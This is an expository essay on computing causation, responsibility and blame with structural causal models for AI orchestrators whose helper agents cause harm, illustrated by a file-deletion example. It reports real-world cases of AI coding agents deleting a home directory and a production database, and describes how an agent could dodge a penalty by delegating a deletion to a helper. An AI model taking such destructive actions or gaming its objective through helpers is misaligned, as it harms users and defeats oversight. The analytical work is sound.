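# Computing responsibility and blame from causal models for AI agents that act through helpers

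## The problem: outcomes an agent brings about through others

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and calling other software. Many agents also assign parts of their work to other agents. The agent that assigns the work is the orchestrator, and the agents that do it are its helpers, whether or not the orchestrator created them. When a helper does damage, someone has to decide how much of it to attribute to the orchestrator, and through it to the people and companies behind the system. Lawyers have long dealt with the human version of this question case by case. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have worked on a different approach, which Halpern (2018) reviews in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*. They write equations for how events depend on one another, then use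 them to compute whether an act caused an outcome, how responsible the actor is for it, and how much blame the actor bears given what it knew. A set of variables with equations of this kind is called a structural causal model.

Suppose a company's disks are filling up, and it tells an orchestrator to free some space. The orchestrator orders a helper to delete old files. The helper mistakes another folder for the one holding the old files and deletes it, along with the only copy of the company's customer records. Nobody asked for the records to be deleted, so who is responsible for the loss?

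Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a similar case. Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude Fable, a model from the AI company Anthropic, for a script to clear out temporary files after his agents finished. Fable started a new copy of itself to check the script for dangers. Anthropic's harness (the software around the model) flagged the script as risky and switched the work to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. The check correctly marked the home directory as dangerous to delete, but its clean-up step reused the same variable name and deleted the directory. Guillemot recovered most of his data. One could blame Fable for ordering the check, or the copy for botching it. One could also blame the harness for the switch, which Tom's Hardware suspects contributed, or Guillemot, who had called Fable's extra safety logic too complicated and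 kept no daily backup.

Blame can spread even when an agent acts without a helper. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes how a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, with a single call to a cloud provider on April 24, 2026. The founder, Jer Crane, contacted lawyers and blamed the accident on an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it makes those connections safe.

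A court has to decide who pays damages, and the orchestrator can't pay them. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that past attempts to treat an AI system as a legal entity have failed, and they expect future attempts to fail too. So the court has to find the people and firms behind the agents. The company might owe damages for choosing its agent carelessly or supervising it badly, or through vicarious liability, the rule that makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong. The software's maker might owe them under product law. According to Gabison and Xian, courts don't favor dividing damages by how much each party contributed, because contributions are so hard to estimate; where courts can't separate the causes, they hold each party liable for the full harm. A defensible way of computing contributions would remove much of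 that difficulty. It might also help with another problem Gabison and Xian raise, that if all the liability falls on the orchestrator, nobody gains by improving the helpers.

The engineer who opens the logs the next morning has to decide what to fix. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe a log that would mislead her. Agent A hands a task to agent B, B uses a third-party tool that calls an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log contains B's call but no trace of A's order. In the storage example, a log like that would lead her to repair the helper, which may be right. But if the order was ambiguous, the next helper will misread it too. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) attributes the difficulty to the division of labor, because the orchestrator has formal authority but sees little of its helpers' reasoning, while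 the helper controls the operation but lacks the wider context. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, a system for auditing groups of robots and software agents, add that existing tools look for one culprit. That goes wrong if either of two commands would have caused the harm alone, or if the harm came from a halt command that a supervisor never sent.

A designer has to decide how much responsibility an agent bears for its helpers' actions before anything has gone wrong. Suppose an agent's objective, the quantity it tries to maximize, adds points for free disk space and subtracts points if the agent itself deletes customer records. Ordering a helper to clear the disk then earns the same points with no risk of the penalty, whatever the helper deletes. Penalizing the agent for everything that happens after it gives an order would instead give it a reason to stop delegating, or to restrict its helpers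 until they are useless. The designer wants a principled penalty between these extremes. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) studies agents that weigh their expected reward against the responsibility they may incur. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, and each would save time by not braking but risk a share of the responsibility for a crash.

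### What a structural causal model is

A variable in such a model stands for something that could have gone one way or another. The storage example with one helper needs three:

- D is 1 if the orchestrator orders the helper to delete old files, and 0 if it doesn't.
- H is 1 if the helper deletes the folder with the customer records, and 0 if it doesn't.
- L is 1 if the company loses the records, and 0 if it keeps them.

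These are the model variables (Halpern's word is "endogenous"), and each has an equation that fixes its value. Two background variables ("exogenous") stand for what the model takes as given. U is 1 if the helper misreads the folder. V is 1 if circumstances, such as full disks and the company's request, lead the orchestrator to give the order. The equations are:

- D = V
- H = D and U
- L = H

"And" gives 1 only if both sides are 1. Halpern compares the equals sign to an assignment in a programming language, where the right-hand side sets the left-hand side and not the reverse. So the order and the misreading determine whether the deletion happens, and the deletion has no effect on the order.

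A context is one setting of all the background variables, so V and U give four contexts. In the context of the accident, V = 1 and U = 1, which makes D = 1, then H = 1, then L = 1. If the helper reads the folder correctly, V = 1 and U = 0, so the order still goes out but H = 0 and L = 0. In the two contexts with V = 0, there is no order and no loss. Each context determines the values of all the other variables because no variable depends on itself through the others. Halpern restricts his account to models without such loops.

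We can use the equations to work out what would have happened otherwise by replacing one variable's equation with a fixed value and recomputing everything downstream. This is called an intervention, and setting D to 0 is usually written D ← 0. In the accident context, D ← 0 gives H = 0 and then L = 0. The misreading is still there (U = 1), but the helper has no order to misread. An intervention leaves everything upstream unchanged. For example, if a permission check blocks the helper, H ← 0 also gives L = 0, but D stays at 1. Setting H to 0 in this way differs from learning that H = 0. Someone who learns that no deletion took place can infer that the orchestrator gave no order or that the helper read the folder correctly, whereas blocking the deletion gives no information about either.

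An outcome counterfactually depends on an act in a given context if both happen in that context and setting the act's variable to some other value would prevent the outcome. In the accident, the loss depends on both the order and the helper's deletion. Lawyers call this the but-for test: but for the order, the company would still have its records.

Halpern argues that it isn't circular to define causes with a model that already contains causal equations, because the equations only express what would follow from interventions, and people agree about that in most examples. An engineer with a copy of the helper could check some of the equations by running the task again without the order. The calculation then determines whether one event actually caused another in a particular case.

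The choice of variables is a more serious difficulty. On Halpern's account only model variables can be causes, and the model above leaves the misreading in the background. No calculation on that model can identify it as a cause, though the engineer might think it the entire cause. To make it a possible cause, the modeler adds a variable M for the misreading, with M = U and H = D and M. Then M ← 0 saves the records exactly as D ← 0 does. Halpern connects the split between background and model variables to the legal distinction between conditions and causes, on which oxygen is normally a condition of a forest fire and the lightning a cause. The mathematics doesn't settle which the misreading is, and a lawyer for the orchestrator's owner would presumably classify it differently from a lawyer for the helper's vendor. Halpern counts this as a feature, because it moves the dispute to which model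 describes the events better, which is what people argue about in court anyway.

### Four versions of the storage example

The case with one helper is easy. Three variants of it change how many commands the orchestrator sends, how many helpers it uses, and how many deletions it takes to lose the records.

In "one command to ten helpers, any one enough", the orchestrator sends the same order to ten helpers, and each misreads it and requests deletion of the records folder. The storage service runs all the requests as a single batch, so no request takes effect before the others, and any one would have been enough. "Ten separate commands, any one enough" differs only in that the orchestrator writes an individual order to each helper. In "one command to nine helpers, all needed", the company keeps a copy of the records on each of nine machines. The orchestrator sends one order to nine helpers,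 each helper wipes the copy on its own machine, and the records are lost only because all nine copies are wiped.

Numbered variables handle this. Hᵢ stands for helper i's deletion, Uᵢ for its misreading, Dᵢ for the order given to it alone, and Vᵢ for the circumstances behind that order. The "or" in the table is 1 if at least one of its terms is 1. The last two columns apply to the context in which the orchestrator gives every order and every helper misreads.

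| Version | Equations | Does L depend on a single command? | Does L depend on a single helper's deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One helper | D = V; H = D and U; L = H | Yes | Yes |
| One command to ten helpers, any one enough | D = V; Hᵢ = D and Uᵢ; L = H₁ or … or H₁₀ | Yes | No |
| Ten separate commands, any one enough | Dᵢ = Vᵢ; Hᵢ = Dᵢ and Uᵢ; L = H₁ or … or H₁₀ | No | No |
| One command to nine helpers, all needed | D = V; Hᵢ = D and Uᵢ; L = H₁ and … and H₉ | Yes | Yes |

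When the orchestrator sends ten separate commands, setting D₁ to 0 leaves L at 1, because the other nine helpers still request the deletion. The same is true of every other command and every helper. By the but-for test, no single action made a difference, even though the records are gone and the orchestrator ordered all of it. If the orchestrator instead sends one message to all ten helpers, the loss does depend on the order. The test's result therefore depends too much on whether an agent sends its instructions together or separately.

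These equations are deterministic. Halpern considers putting probabilities into the equations and finds that this complicates the definitions a good deal. It is simpler to put the uncertainty on the background variables. Suppose each helper misreads its order with probability p, independently of the others. Once the orchestrator has given its orders, the chance of a loss is p with one helper, 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ in both versions with ten helpers, and p⁹ with nine helpers and nine copies. For p = 0.01, these chances are 1%, about 9.6%, and one in a billion billion. The last figure is unreliable, because nine copies of one model that read the same order may well misread it in the same way. If they always do, the chance is 1%.

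### Why a computable rule appeals

The law already has a test for outcomes that one party brings about through another. An employer is liable for an employee's wrongful act if the act falls within the scope of employment, meaning roughly that it was close enough to the job. This makes a business responsible for the risks of its work, but not for everything its staff do. Gabison and Xian note that hiring a contractor doesn't trigger this liability, and courts distinguish contractors from employees by looking at the contract and the control exercised. A judge can apply such an open standard because a judge hears one case at a time, with hindsight and with lawyers on both sides. Scoring an agent's behavior millions of times in training, or auditing thousands of commands, requires a rule that a machine can apply. Nian and colleagues build policy checks on such rules, for example that a certain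 tool requires prior user approval. A program compares the rule with the log and returns "comply", "violate" or "undecidable". *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a number from 0 to 1 for every combination of party, harm and dimension of responsibility, but somebody still has to choose how much weight each dimension gets. Du and Chen want to turn the argument over blame into "a calculation over evidence", which they intend as an input to legal judgments that people still make.

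Getting from the equations to a score that could do any of this takes several steps, in this order:

1. Build the model, which means choosing the variables and defending each equation, since two reasonable models of one accident can give different verdicts.
2. Test whether the order was an actual cause of the loss. The Halpern–Pearl definitions extend the but-for test to cases like the ten separate commands.
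3. Grade the responsibility. Being a cause is a yes-or-no matter, and the grade is a number from 0 to 1.
4. Bring in what the orchestrator knew and what it was aiming at. The equations are the same whether or not it had reason to expect a misreading.
5. Divide the responsibility between the orchestrator and its helpers.
6. Run the calculation on records of real AI systems, where logs have gaps and nobody supplies the equations.
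7. Compare the scores with the blame that people assign, and with what a court would decide under the scope-of-employment test.
8. Put the score into an AI's objective, so that what the helpers might delete counts before the order goes out.

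## Building the model and testing whether an act was a cause

None of the ten separate commands passes the but-for test, because the test changes only one event, and any of the other nine commands would still have lost the records. In the standard example, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match. Either alone would have started the fire, so by the but-for test the arsonist didn't cause it.

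In 2001 Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed asking whether the outcome would have depended on the act under some contingency, meaning a case in which certain other variables are set by hand. If we set the lightning to 0, the fire does depend on the match. Deciding which contingencies to allow is hard, because without limits far too many events count as causes. Halpern and Pearl revised their rules for allowing contingencies in 2005, and Halpern revised them again in 2015.

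### The definition, clause by clause

The 2001 version is now known as the original definition. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, state it as three conditions. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome, in a given model and context, if:

- AC1: X = x and the outcome both happen in that context.
- AC2: We can divide the model variables into two groups, Z (which includes X) and W, and find another value for X and a setting for W, such that:
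  - (a) giving X the other value and W that setting prevents the outcome;
  - (b) giving X its actual value, with W still at that setting, brings the outcome about, even if we also return any of the variables in Z to their actual values.
- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC2.

AC3 is needed because X can be a combination of events. Without it, "the orchestrator gave the order and also sent a status message" would count as a cause whenever the order did. Z is roughly the path from the act to the outcome, and W is everything off that path. The setting that makes the outcome depend on the act is called a witness.

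In the version with ten separate commands, any one of which is enough to destroy the records, we can test whether the command to helper 1, D₁ = 1, was a cause. The command was sent and the records are gone, so AC1 holds. Let W be the other nine commands, all set to 0. If we also set D₁ to 0, no helper is told to delete the folder, so none does and L = 0, which satisfies AC2(a). If we return D₁ to 1, helper 1 deletes the folder and L = 1. This remains true if we return any of the other helpers' deletions to their actual value of 1, so AC2(b) holds. AC3 holds because D₁ = 1 is a single event. The command to helper 1 is therefore a cause, and by the same argument, so is each of the other nine.

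### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

AC2(b) makes no difference in that example, but it is needed in a case from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, but Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Nearly everyone wants to say that Suzy's throw was a cause and Billy's wasn't. The but-for test fails again, since Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown.

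A naive model has three variables, ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters), with BS = ST or BT. When either throw is set to 0, the shattering depends on the other, so both throws are causes. That is correct if the two rocks hit at the same moment, but the model can't represent one rock hitting first.

Chockler and Halpern's better model adds SH (Suzy's rock hits the bottle) and BH (Billy's rock hits it):

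- SH = ST
- BH = BT and not SH
- BS = SH or BH

When both throw, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. Suzy's throw is still a cause by the same contingency as before, because with BT set to 0, the bottle shatters if and only if she throws. Billy's throw satisfies AC2(a) in the same way, because with ST set to 0, the bottle shatters if and only if he throws. But AC2(b) requires the bottle to shatter even if we return BH to its actual value of 0, and it doesn't shatter when Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock doesn't hit. No other way of dividing the variables satisfies both conditions, so Billy's throw isn't a cause.

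The definition and the story are the same in both models, so the verdict on Billy changed only because the modeler added two variables. Halpern concludes that a model can separate a real cause from a preempted one only if some variable's value depends on which of them brought about the outcome. He compares such a variable to evidence in a shooting, where whether the bullet entered on the left or the right side shows whose shot killed the victim.

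The storage example has avoided this problem so far because the service runs all the requests as one batch. Suppose it runs them one at a time instead, and helper 1's request comes first. The other nine then return an error because the folder no longer exists. Let Hᵢ now mean only that helper i requests the deletion, and let Rᵢ be 1 if that request actually removes the folder. Then R₁ = H₁, each later Rᵢ is 1 only if Hᵢ is 1 and no earlier request has removed the folder, and the records are lost if any Rᵢ is 1. This is the rock-throwing model with nine Billys instead of one. Helper 1's request and the command behind it are causes of the loss, and the other nine commands and requests are not. The error messages in the log, like the bullet wound, show which act took effect. An engineer who leaves them out of the model will find ten causes instead of a single command and a single request. The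 other nine commands were equally careless, and they drop out only because of the order in which the server handled the requests. What the orchestrator knew enters the calculation only with the degree of blame.

### Holding the other variables at their actual values

The original definition still allows too many contingencies. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, recounts a counterexample that Hopkins and Pearl published in 2003. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C kills the prisoner. The original definition counts A's loading the gun as a cause of the death, because the death would depend on it if B shot and C didn't. Similarly, an orchestrator might give helper 2 permission to delete records that helper 1 then deletes using its own permissions. Even if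 helper 2 never used its permission, the original definition would count the orchestrator as a cause of the deletion.

The updated definition, from 2005, blocks this by strengthening AC2(b). The outcome must still happen even if we apply only part of the setting for W. If we stop C from shooting but leave B as he was, the prisoner lives, so A's act isn't a cause.

Halpern's 2015 version, the modified definition, is simpler. While we change X, we may hold other variables W fixed, but only at their actual values. This makes AC2(b) unnecessary, because the outcome still happens when X and W both have their actual values. In the rock-throwing model, we hold BH at 0, since Billy's rock didn't hit, and set Suzy's throw to 0. The bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's rock hits whatever he does, and the bottle still breaks when we hold other variables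 at their actual values.

Under the modified definition, by contrast, none of the ten separate commands is a cause by itself. To make the loss depend on D₁ alone, we would have to set the other nine commands to 0, but the definition only lets us hold them at their actual value, 1. The ten commands together are a cause, because setting all of them to 0 saves the records and setting only nine to 0 doesn't. Each command is therefore what Halpern calls "part of a cause", and he notes that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense. He also proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier ones. The reverse doesn't hold, so the modified definition is stricter.

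He concedes that many people would say the lightning caused the fire, not that it was part of a cause. But his definition separates cases where either event was enough from cases where both were needed, which the earlier definitions don't do.

However, Halpern shows that adding variables for the mechanism can turn part of a cause into a cause. The ten commands are an example. Let E be 1 if all ten requests were in the batch that deleted the folder, let P be 1 if some but not all were, and let L = E or P. In the accident, E = 1 and P = 0. If we hold P at 0 and cancel the first command, E also becomes 0, so the records survive and D₁ is a cause by itself. Halpern thinks this result is desirable because somebody who puts the mechanism into the model cares about how the outcome came about, and each command was needed for it to happen that way. A likely objection is that the company lost the same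 records either way.

### Allowable settings and what is normal

Some contingencies are technically available but silly. Chockler and Halpern describe an early remedy, which is to use only contingencies on a list of allowable settings. Their example is the setting in which Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, and his rock misses. A modeler might disallow this setting because it contradicts the assumption that Billy never misses. That choice also affects how much responsibility Suzy gets.

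Another case shows why the equations need such a supplement. An assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee. The man's bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and the man survives. Under the original definition, the antidote is a cause of his survival, because his survival would have depended on it if the assassin had used the poison. Most people would disagree. But "no poison" and "antidote" are each enough for survival, just as lightning and the match are each enough for the fire. The two cases have the same equations, so a definition that uses only equations has to treat them alike. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) calls this the problem of isomorphism and uses judgments of what is normal to deal with it.

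*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) ranks worlds by how normal they are, where a world is a complete assignment of values to the variables. The most normal worlds have rank 0, and less normal ones have higher ranks. AC2(a) may use a witness only if its rank is no higher than that of the actual world. In the coffee example, the paper gives rank 0 to worlds with neither poison nor antidote, rank 1 to worlds with one of them, and rank 2 to worlds with both. It concludes that the antidote isn't a cause because the world with the poison is less normal than the actual one. But under these ranks, the actual world (antidote only) and the witness (poison only) both have rank 1, so the witness is admissible and the antidote is still a cause. Ranking poisoning as less normal than antidotes would give the paper's conclusion. Halpern's later review replaces the numbers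 with an ordering in which two worlds can be incomparable. He treats these two as incomparable, which excludes the witness. Under the modified definition, the antidote isn't a cause even without a ranking, though it is part of a cause, together with the assassin's change of heart.

Normality is most useful for failures to act. Suppose Billy is in a hospital with 100 doctors, and the one assigned to him forgets to treat him. If the model has a variable for each doctor, Billy's illness depends on all of them, since any could have treated him. Halpern and Hitchcock give rank 1 to worlds where the assigned doctor treats him, rank 2 to worlds where a doctor is assigned and nobody treats him, and rank 3 to worlds where some other doctor steps in. The actual world has rank 2, so the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause and the other 99 doctors' omissions don't. By the same reasoning, the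 monitoring agent's failure to halt the deletion would count as a cause, but not the inaction of a hundred other agents that had permission to stop it and no reason to look.

Normality doesn't combine easily with the modified definition. Under that definition, the only witness for Suzy's throw is the world where she doesn't throw and Billy misses, which he never does. If the modeler excludes this world as too abnormal, her throw is no longer a cause by itself. The smallest combination that satisfies the definition is then both throws together. This makes Billy's throw part of a cause, which the extra variables were supposed to prevent.

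### Testing the orchestrator's command

We apply the test to all four versions in the context where every order goes out and every helper misreads it. Halpern proves that if an outcome depends on a single event by the but-for test, that event is a cause under the original, updated and modified definitions. Most of the table's entries follow from this result, and the rest follow from the argument about the ten commands.

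| Version | A single command | A single helper's deletion |
|---|---|---|
| One helper | Cause | Cause |
| One command to ten helpers, any one enough | Cause | Cause (original); part of a cause (modified) |
| Ten separate commands, any one enough | Cause (original); part of a cause (modified) | Cause (original); part of a cause (modified) |
| One command to nine helpers, all needed | Cause | Cause |

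So the orchestrator's orders are a cause of the loss under every version of the definition, though the modified version requires counting the ten separate commands together. The orchestrator can't avoid this result by splitting its instructions, as it could under the but-for test.

The order would still be a cause if the helper had decided to delete the records instead of misreading the order. Let C be 1 if the helper chooses to delete them, with H = D and C. Without the order the helper never starts the job, so D ← 0 gives L = 0 whatever C is. The choice is also a cause. The equations treat a choice like any other variable, and any number of choices can lie between a cause and its effect.

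Legal causation sometimes differs from causation under the plain definitions. Halpern cites the doctrine of intervening causes, under which a person isn't causally responsible for an outcome that came about only because of someone else's later deliberate act or some very improbable event. Suppose Anne negligently spills gasoline. Under this doctrine, her spill is a cause of the fire if Bob carelessly drops a cigarette in it, but not if he throws the cigarette in maliciously. Under the plain definitions, Anne is a cause in both cases.

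Halpern says that a model with normality can capture the doctrine. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) describes one way to do this, which is to grade causes by how normal their witnesses are. In its example, a professor and an administrative assistant both take pens from an office, leaving none. The policy allows assistants to take pens but forbids professors to. The witness for the professor's act is a world where he obeys the policy. That world is more normal than the witness for the assistant's act, so the professor's act is the better cause.

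To apply this to the storage example, suppose that giving the order and withholding it are equally ordinary (rank 0), a misreading adds 1, and deliberate sabotage adds 3. After a misreading, the actual world has rank 1. The witness for the order is the world where no order goes out and the helper would still have misread one. It also has rank 1, so the order is a cause. The witness for the misreading has rank 0. After sabotage, the actual world and the witness for the order both have rank 3, while the witness for the sabotage has rank 0. The order is still a cause, but it is now a much worse one compared with the helper's act. This is close to the lawyers' doctrine, except that the law often drops the earlier actor altogether.

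But the result depends heavily on the ranks. Suppose withholding the order is out of the ordinary, because the disks were full and the company had asked for space, so it adds 1 to a world's rank. Then after an innocent misreading, the witness for the order has rank 2 against the actual world's 1, and the order is no longer a cause, because the orchestrator did what it normally does. If company policy required the user's approval before any deletion and the orchestrator skipped that step, the ranks reverse and the order is a cause again. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that a modeler can defeat any causal claim by ranking the actual world as more normal than every witness. They answer that psychology and law supply standards for criticizing a ranking, such as how often something happens, moral rules, institutional policies and how a part is supposed to function. For agents, written policy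 is probably the best source of such standards, since nobody has long experience of how an orchestrator ordinarily behaves.

An auditor should also test the order against the loss directly, as in the table, rather than establish causation link by link. Halpern gives a case where Monday's doctor treats Billy, so Tuesday's doctor doesn't, and a second dose would have killed him. Monday's treatment caused Tuesday's omission, and the omission caused Billy to be alive on Wednesday. But Monday's treatment didn't cause him to be alive, because without it Tuesday's doctor would have treated him and he'd have been fine. In the same way, an order can cause a helper's act, and the act can cause the loss, without the order causing the loss.

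### Comparison with the NESS test

Tort lawyers have their own remedy for the failure of the but-for test. Under the NESS test, an event is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. The events in the set must all have happened, and together they must have been enough for the outcome, but not enough without the event being tested. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described the idea, and the legal scholar Richard Wright developed it.

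The NESS test handles cases with two sufficient causes without any hypothetical changes to other events. With ten separate commands, the first command and helper 1's misreading are together enough to lose the records, but the misreading alone isn't. So the first command is a cause, as it is under the original definition. In the version with nine copies, the sufficient set contains the one order and all nine misreadings, and each is necessary for the set to be sufficient. The NESS test and the original definition give the same results for all four versions of the storage example.

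The two tests can give different answers in cases of preemption. Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison acts. The poisoning and the drinking look like a sufficient set, which would make Claire's act a cause of the death. Wright replies that the poison is a cause only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern finds this unconvincing because the two events guarantee her death with or without the extra condition. If she was alive, the poison killed her, and if she wasn't, she was already dead. He also asks whether, if we add that condition, we need others saying that she wasn't immune and that nobody gave her an antidote. In his view, Wright's test lacks a definition of "sufficient". The equations of a causal model supply one, and if the model has a variable for whether she was alive when the poison took effect, the shot is a cause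 and the poisoning isn't. The late requests in the storage example raise the same problem. A command and a misreading that led only to a "folder not found" error still look like a sufficient set for the loss, unless we use a model that represents which request took effect first.

The original and updated definitions and the NESS test share a weakness, in that their verdicts can depend on which values a variable can take. In one example, one factory discharges 15 units of effluent, another discharges 13, and 14 are enough to do the damage. The 15 units are a cause by the but-for test. Under the original and updated definitions, the 13 units are also a cause if the first factory could have discharged 4 units, because the damage would then depend on the second factory. They aren't a cause if the first factory could only discharge 0 or 15. Halpern argues that the NESS verdict changes in the same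 way, depending on whether a discharge of 4 units is a possible event. Under the modified definition the 13 units are never a cause, because the first factory's discharge has to stay at 15.

Several authors have tried to express the NESS test in structural equations. Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) gives a definition in the spirit of the test, with conditions under which it agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition. Those conditions hold in all the examples Halpern and Pearl had considered. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) formalizes Wright's test and adds a requirement that the cause make a counterfactual difference. These definitions bring the legal test closer to one that can be computed, though a court that adopted either would still need an agreed set of variables.

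### How a bad choice of variables shows

Halpern and Hitchcock hold that once the modeler has chosen the variables, the world determines the equations, because we can in principle check what each intervention does. The choice of variables is partly subjective. A traffic engineer may attribute a car crash to the road design and a sociologist may attribute it to the pub nearby, and both can be right. Still, some choices are plainly bad, usually in recognizable ways.

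Circular equations usually arise because one variable covers two moments. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, a camper will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May, and he will start a fire if he goes. If one variable represents fire in both months, he goes exactly when there is no fire, and there is a fire exactly when he goes, so the equations have no solution. The storage example can have the same problem. If F means "the disks are full", the orchestrator gives the order when F = 1, and a successful clean-up makes F = 0, which withdraws the order. The modeler needs separate variables for the disks before and after the clean-up.

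A variable's range is too small if the model can't express a rule that everybody knows. Suppose soldiers obey the higher-ranking officer when orders conflict, and a major and a sergeant both order them to march. If each officer's variable can only be "orders a march" or "gives no order", the model can't represent a conflict, so each variable needs a third value for some other order. Similarly, if a helper takes instructions from an orchestrator and a human supervisor, the variable for each one's order should distinguish "delete the old files", "move them to the archive" and no order at all.

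If an intervention makes no sense, two variables overlap logically. For example, if one variable stands for "Martha says hello" and another for "Martha says hello loudly", we can set the first to 0 and the second to 1, which is impossible. The opposite mistake is to combine independent events in one variable. If H is 1 when Suzy's rock hits and 0 when Billy's does, the model can't represent both rocks missing, and Suzy's throw stops being a cause. Similarly, a log field that records which helper deleted the folder, with no value for "nobody", would stop the helpers' actions from counting as causes.

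Sometimes a variable's values already include the verdict on what caused the outcome. Halpern considers a variable for the bottle with three values: whole, shattered by Suzy's rock, and shattered by Billy's. This gives the right answer, but he says it borders on cheating, because somebody had to decide the cause before filling in the value. Incident reports often contain similar fields, such as "root cause: helper 1", and a model built from them will return whatever the person who filled in the report believed.

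Finally, adding a variable to a model may change the verdict. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest imagining a sequence of ever more detailed models. If the verdict keeps switching back and forth, a lawyer has good grounds to object to any one of them. If it stops changing at some point, that is a strong reason to accept the model where the changes stopped. In 2011 they suspected, but had no theorem showing, that new variables matter only when they open a new path from cause to effect. A variable for the time an order spends in a queue lies on the existing path from command to deletion and should change nothing. The variables that record which request removed the folder create a path from one helper's request to whether another's succeeds, and they change the verdict on nine out of ten helpers. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) found the Halpern–Pearl definition resilient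 to the known counterexamples, given the right variables. It also concluded that a story doesn't determine which variables to use, and that modelers can abuse that freedom.

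## Grading responsibility from 0 to 1

Under the original definition, each of the ten separate commands is as much a cause of the loss as the order to a single helper, even though cancelling any one of the ten would have changed nothing. Chockler and Halpern capture this difference with a number, the degree of responsibility, based on how many other things would have had to be different before the outcome depended on the act.

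### Counting changes

The degree of responsibility of X = x for an outcome, in a given model and context, is:

- 0 if X = x isn't a cause of the outcome;
- 1/(k + 1) if it is, where k is the fewest other variables we have to change from their actual values before the outcome depends on X.

The changes must form a contingency that satisfies AC2. We count only the variables we set by hand to a new value, not those we hold at their actual values or those that change downstream through the equations. If the outcome already depends on X, then k = 0 and the degree is 1.

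Chockler and Halpern's main example is an election with eleven voters. Suppose Mr. B beats Mr. G 11–0. If five voters switch, the count becomes 6–5 and each remaining vote for Mr. B is decisive. So k = 5 for every voter, and each has degree of responsibility 1/6. If Mr. B wins 6–5, each of his six voters is decisive and has degree 1. The five who voted for Mr. G have degree 0, since they didn't cause the victory. If Mr. B wins 1001–0, 500 others have to switch before a vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/501.

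In the naive model, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw once we cancel Billy's, so k = 1 and her degree is 1/2. In the finer model, we can leave Billy's throw alone and hold BH, the variable for his rock hitting the bottle, at its actual value of 0. The shattering then depends on Suzy's throw with nothing else changed, so her degree is 1. But if the modeler disallows the setting in which Billy throws and misses, we have to cancel Billy's throw, and Suzy's degree is 1/2 again. Chockler and Halpern favor this restriction, presumably because the bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw. (In their closing discussion, they give Suzy's degree as 0 or 1/2, which contradicts their calculation and is probably a slip.) Billy's degree in the finer model is 0 with or without the restriction.

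### The formula for the modified definition

Halpern's modified definition doesn't allow changes of this kind, so there are none to count. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) instead gives an event a degree of responsibility of 1/k if it is part of a cause, where k is the smallest possible sum of the number of variables in the cause and the number held fixed. Otherwise its degree is 0.

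In the 11–0 election, the smallest cause that includes a given vote consists of six votes, because Mr. B still wins if only five voters switch. Each voter's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/6, as before. In the finer rock-throwing model, Suzy's throw is a cause by itself, but only if we hold BH at 0. With one variable in the cause and one held fixed, k = 2, so her degree is 1/2, and we don't need a list of allowable settings to get this result. This formula counts a variable held fixed the same as a changed one, while the original formula doesn't count it at all, and this difference matters several times below.

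### Scores for the storage example

As before, we consider the context in which every order goes out and every helper misreads it.

With one helper, the loss depends on the command and on the helper's deletion. Both have degree 1 under either formula.

When one command goes to ten helpers and any one of them is enough to cause the loss, the loss still depends on the command, so the command has degree 1. The two definitions give different degrees for a single helper's deletion. Under the original definition, we set the command to 0, so the other nine helpers do nothing and the loss depends on whether helper 1 deletes the folder. We made one change, so helper 1's deletion has degree 1/2, as does every other helper's. Under the modified definition, the smallest cause that includes helper 1's deletion is all ten deletions together, so helper 1's deletion has degree 1/10.

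The 1/2 depends on a slightly odd contingency in which helper 1 deletes the folder without being ordered to. A modeler could rule this out as not allowable, as with Billy's miss. We would then have to block the other nine deletions one by one, for example with a permission check, and the original formula would also give 1/10. Du and Chen use the modified formula and describe it as recovering the original degree of responsibility, but the two can differ by a factor of five, as they do here.

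With ten separate commands, the loss depends on the first command only after we cancel the other nine, so k = 9 and the degree of responsibility is 1/10. The modified formula also gives 1/10, because the cause is all ten commands together. The same calculation gives each helper 1/10.

With nine helpers and nine copies, the loss depends on every deletion and on the command, so everything has degree 1.

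| Version | Each command | Each helper's deletion | Sum of all the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One helper | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One command to ten helpers, any one enough | 1 | 1/2 (original); 1/10 (modified) | 6 (original); 2 (modified) |
| Ten separate commands, any one enough | 1/10 | 1/10 | 2 |
| One command to nine helpers, all needed | 1 | 1 | 10 |

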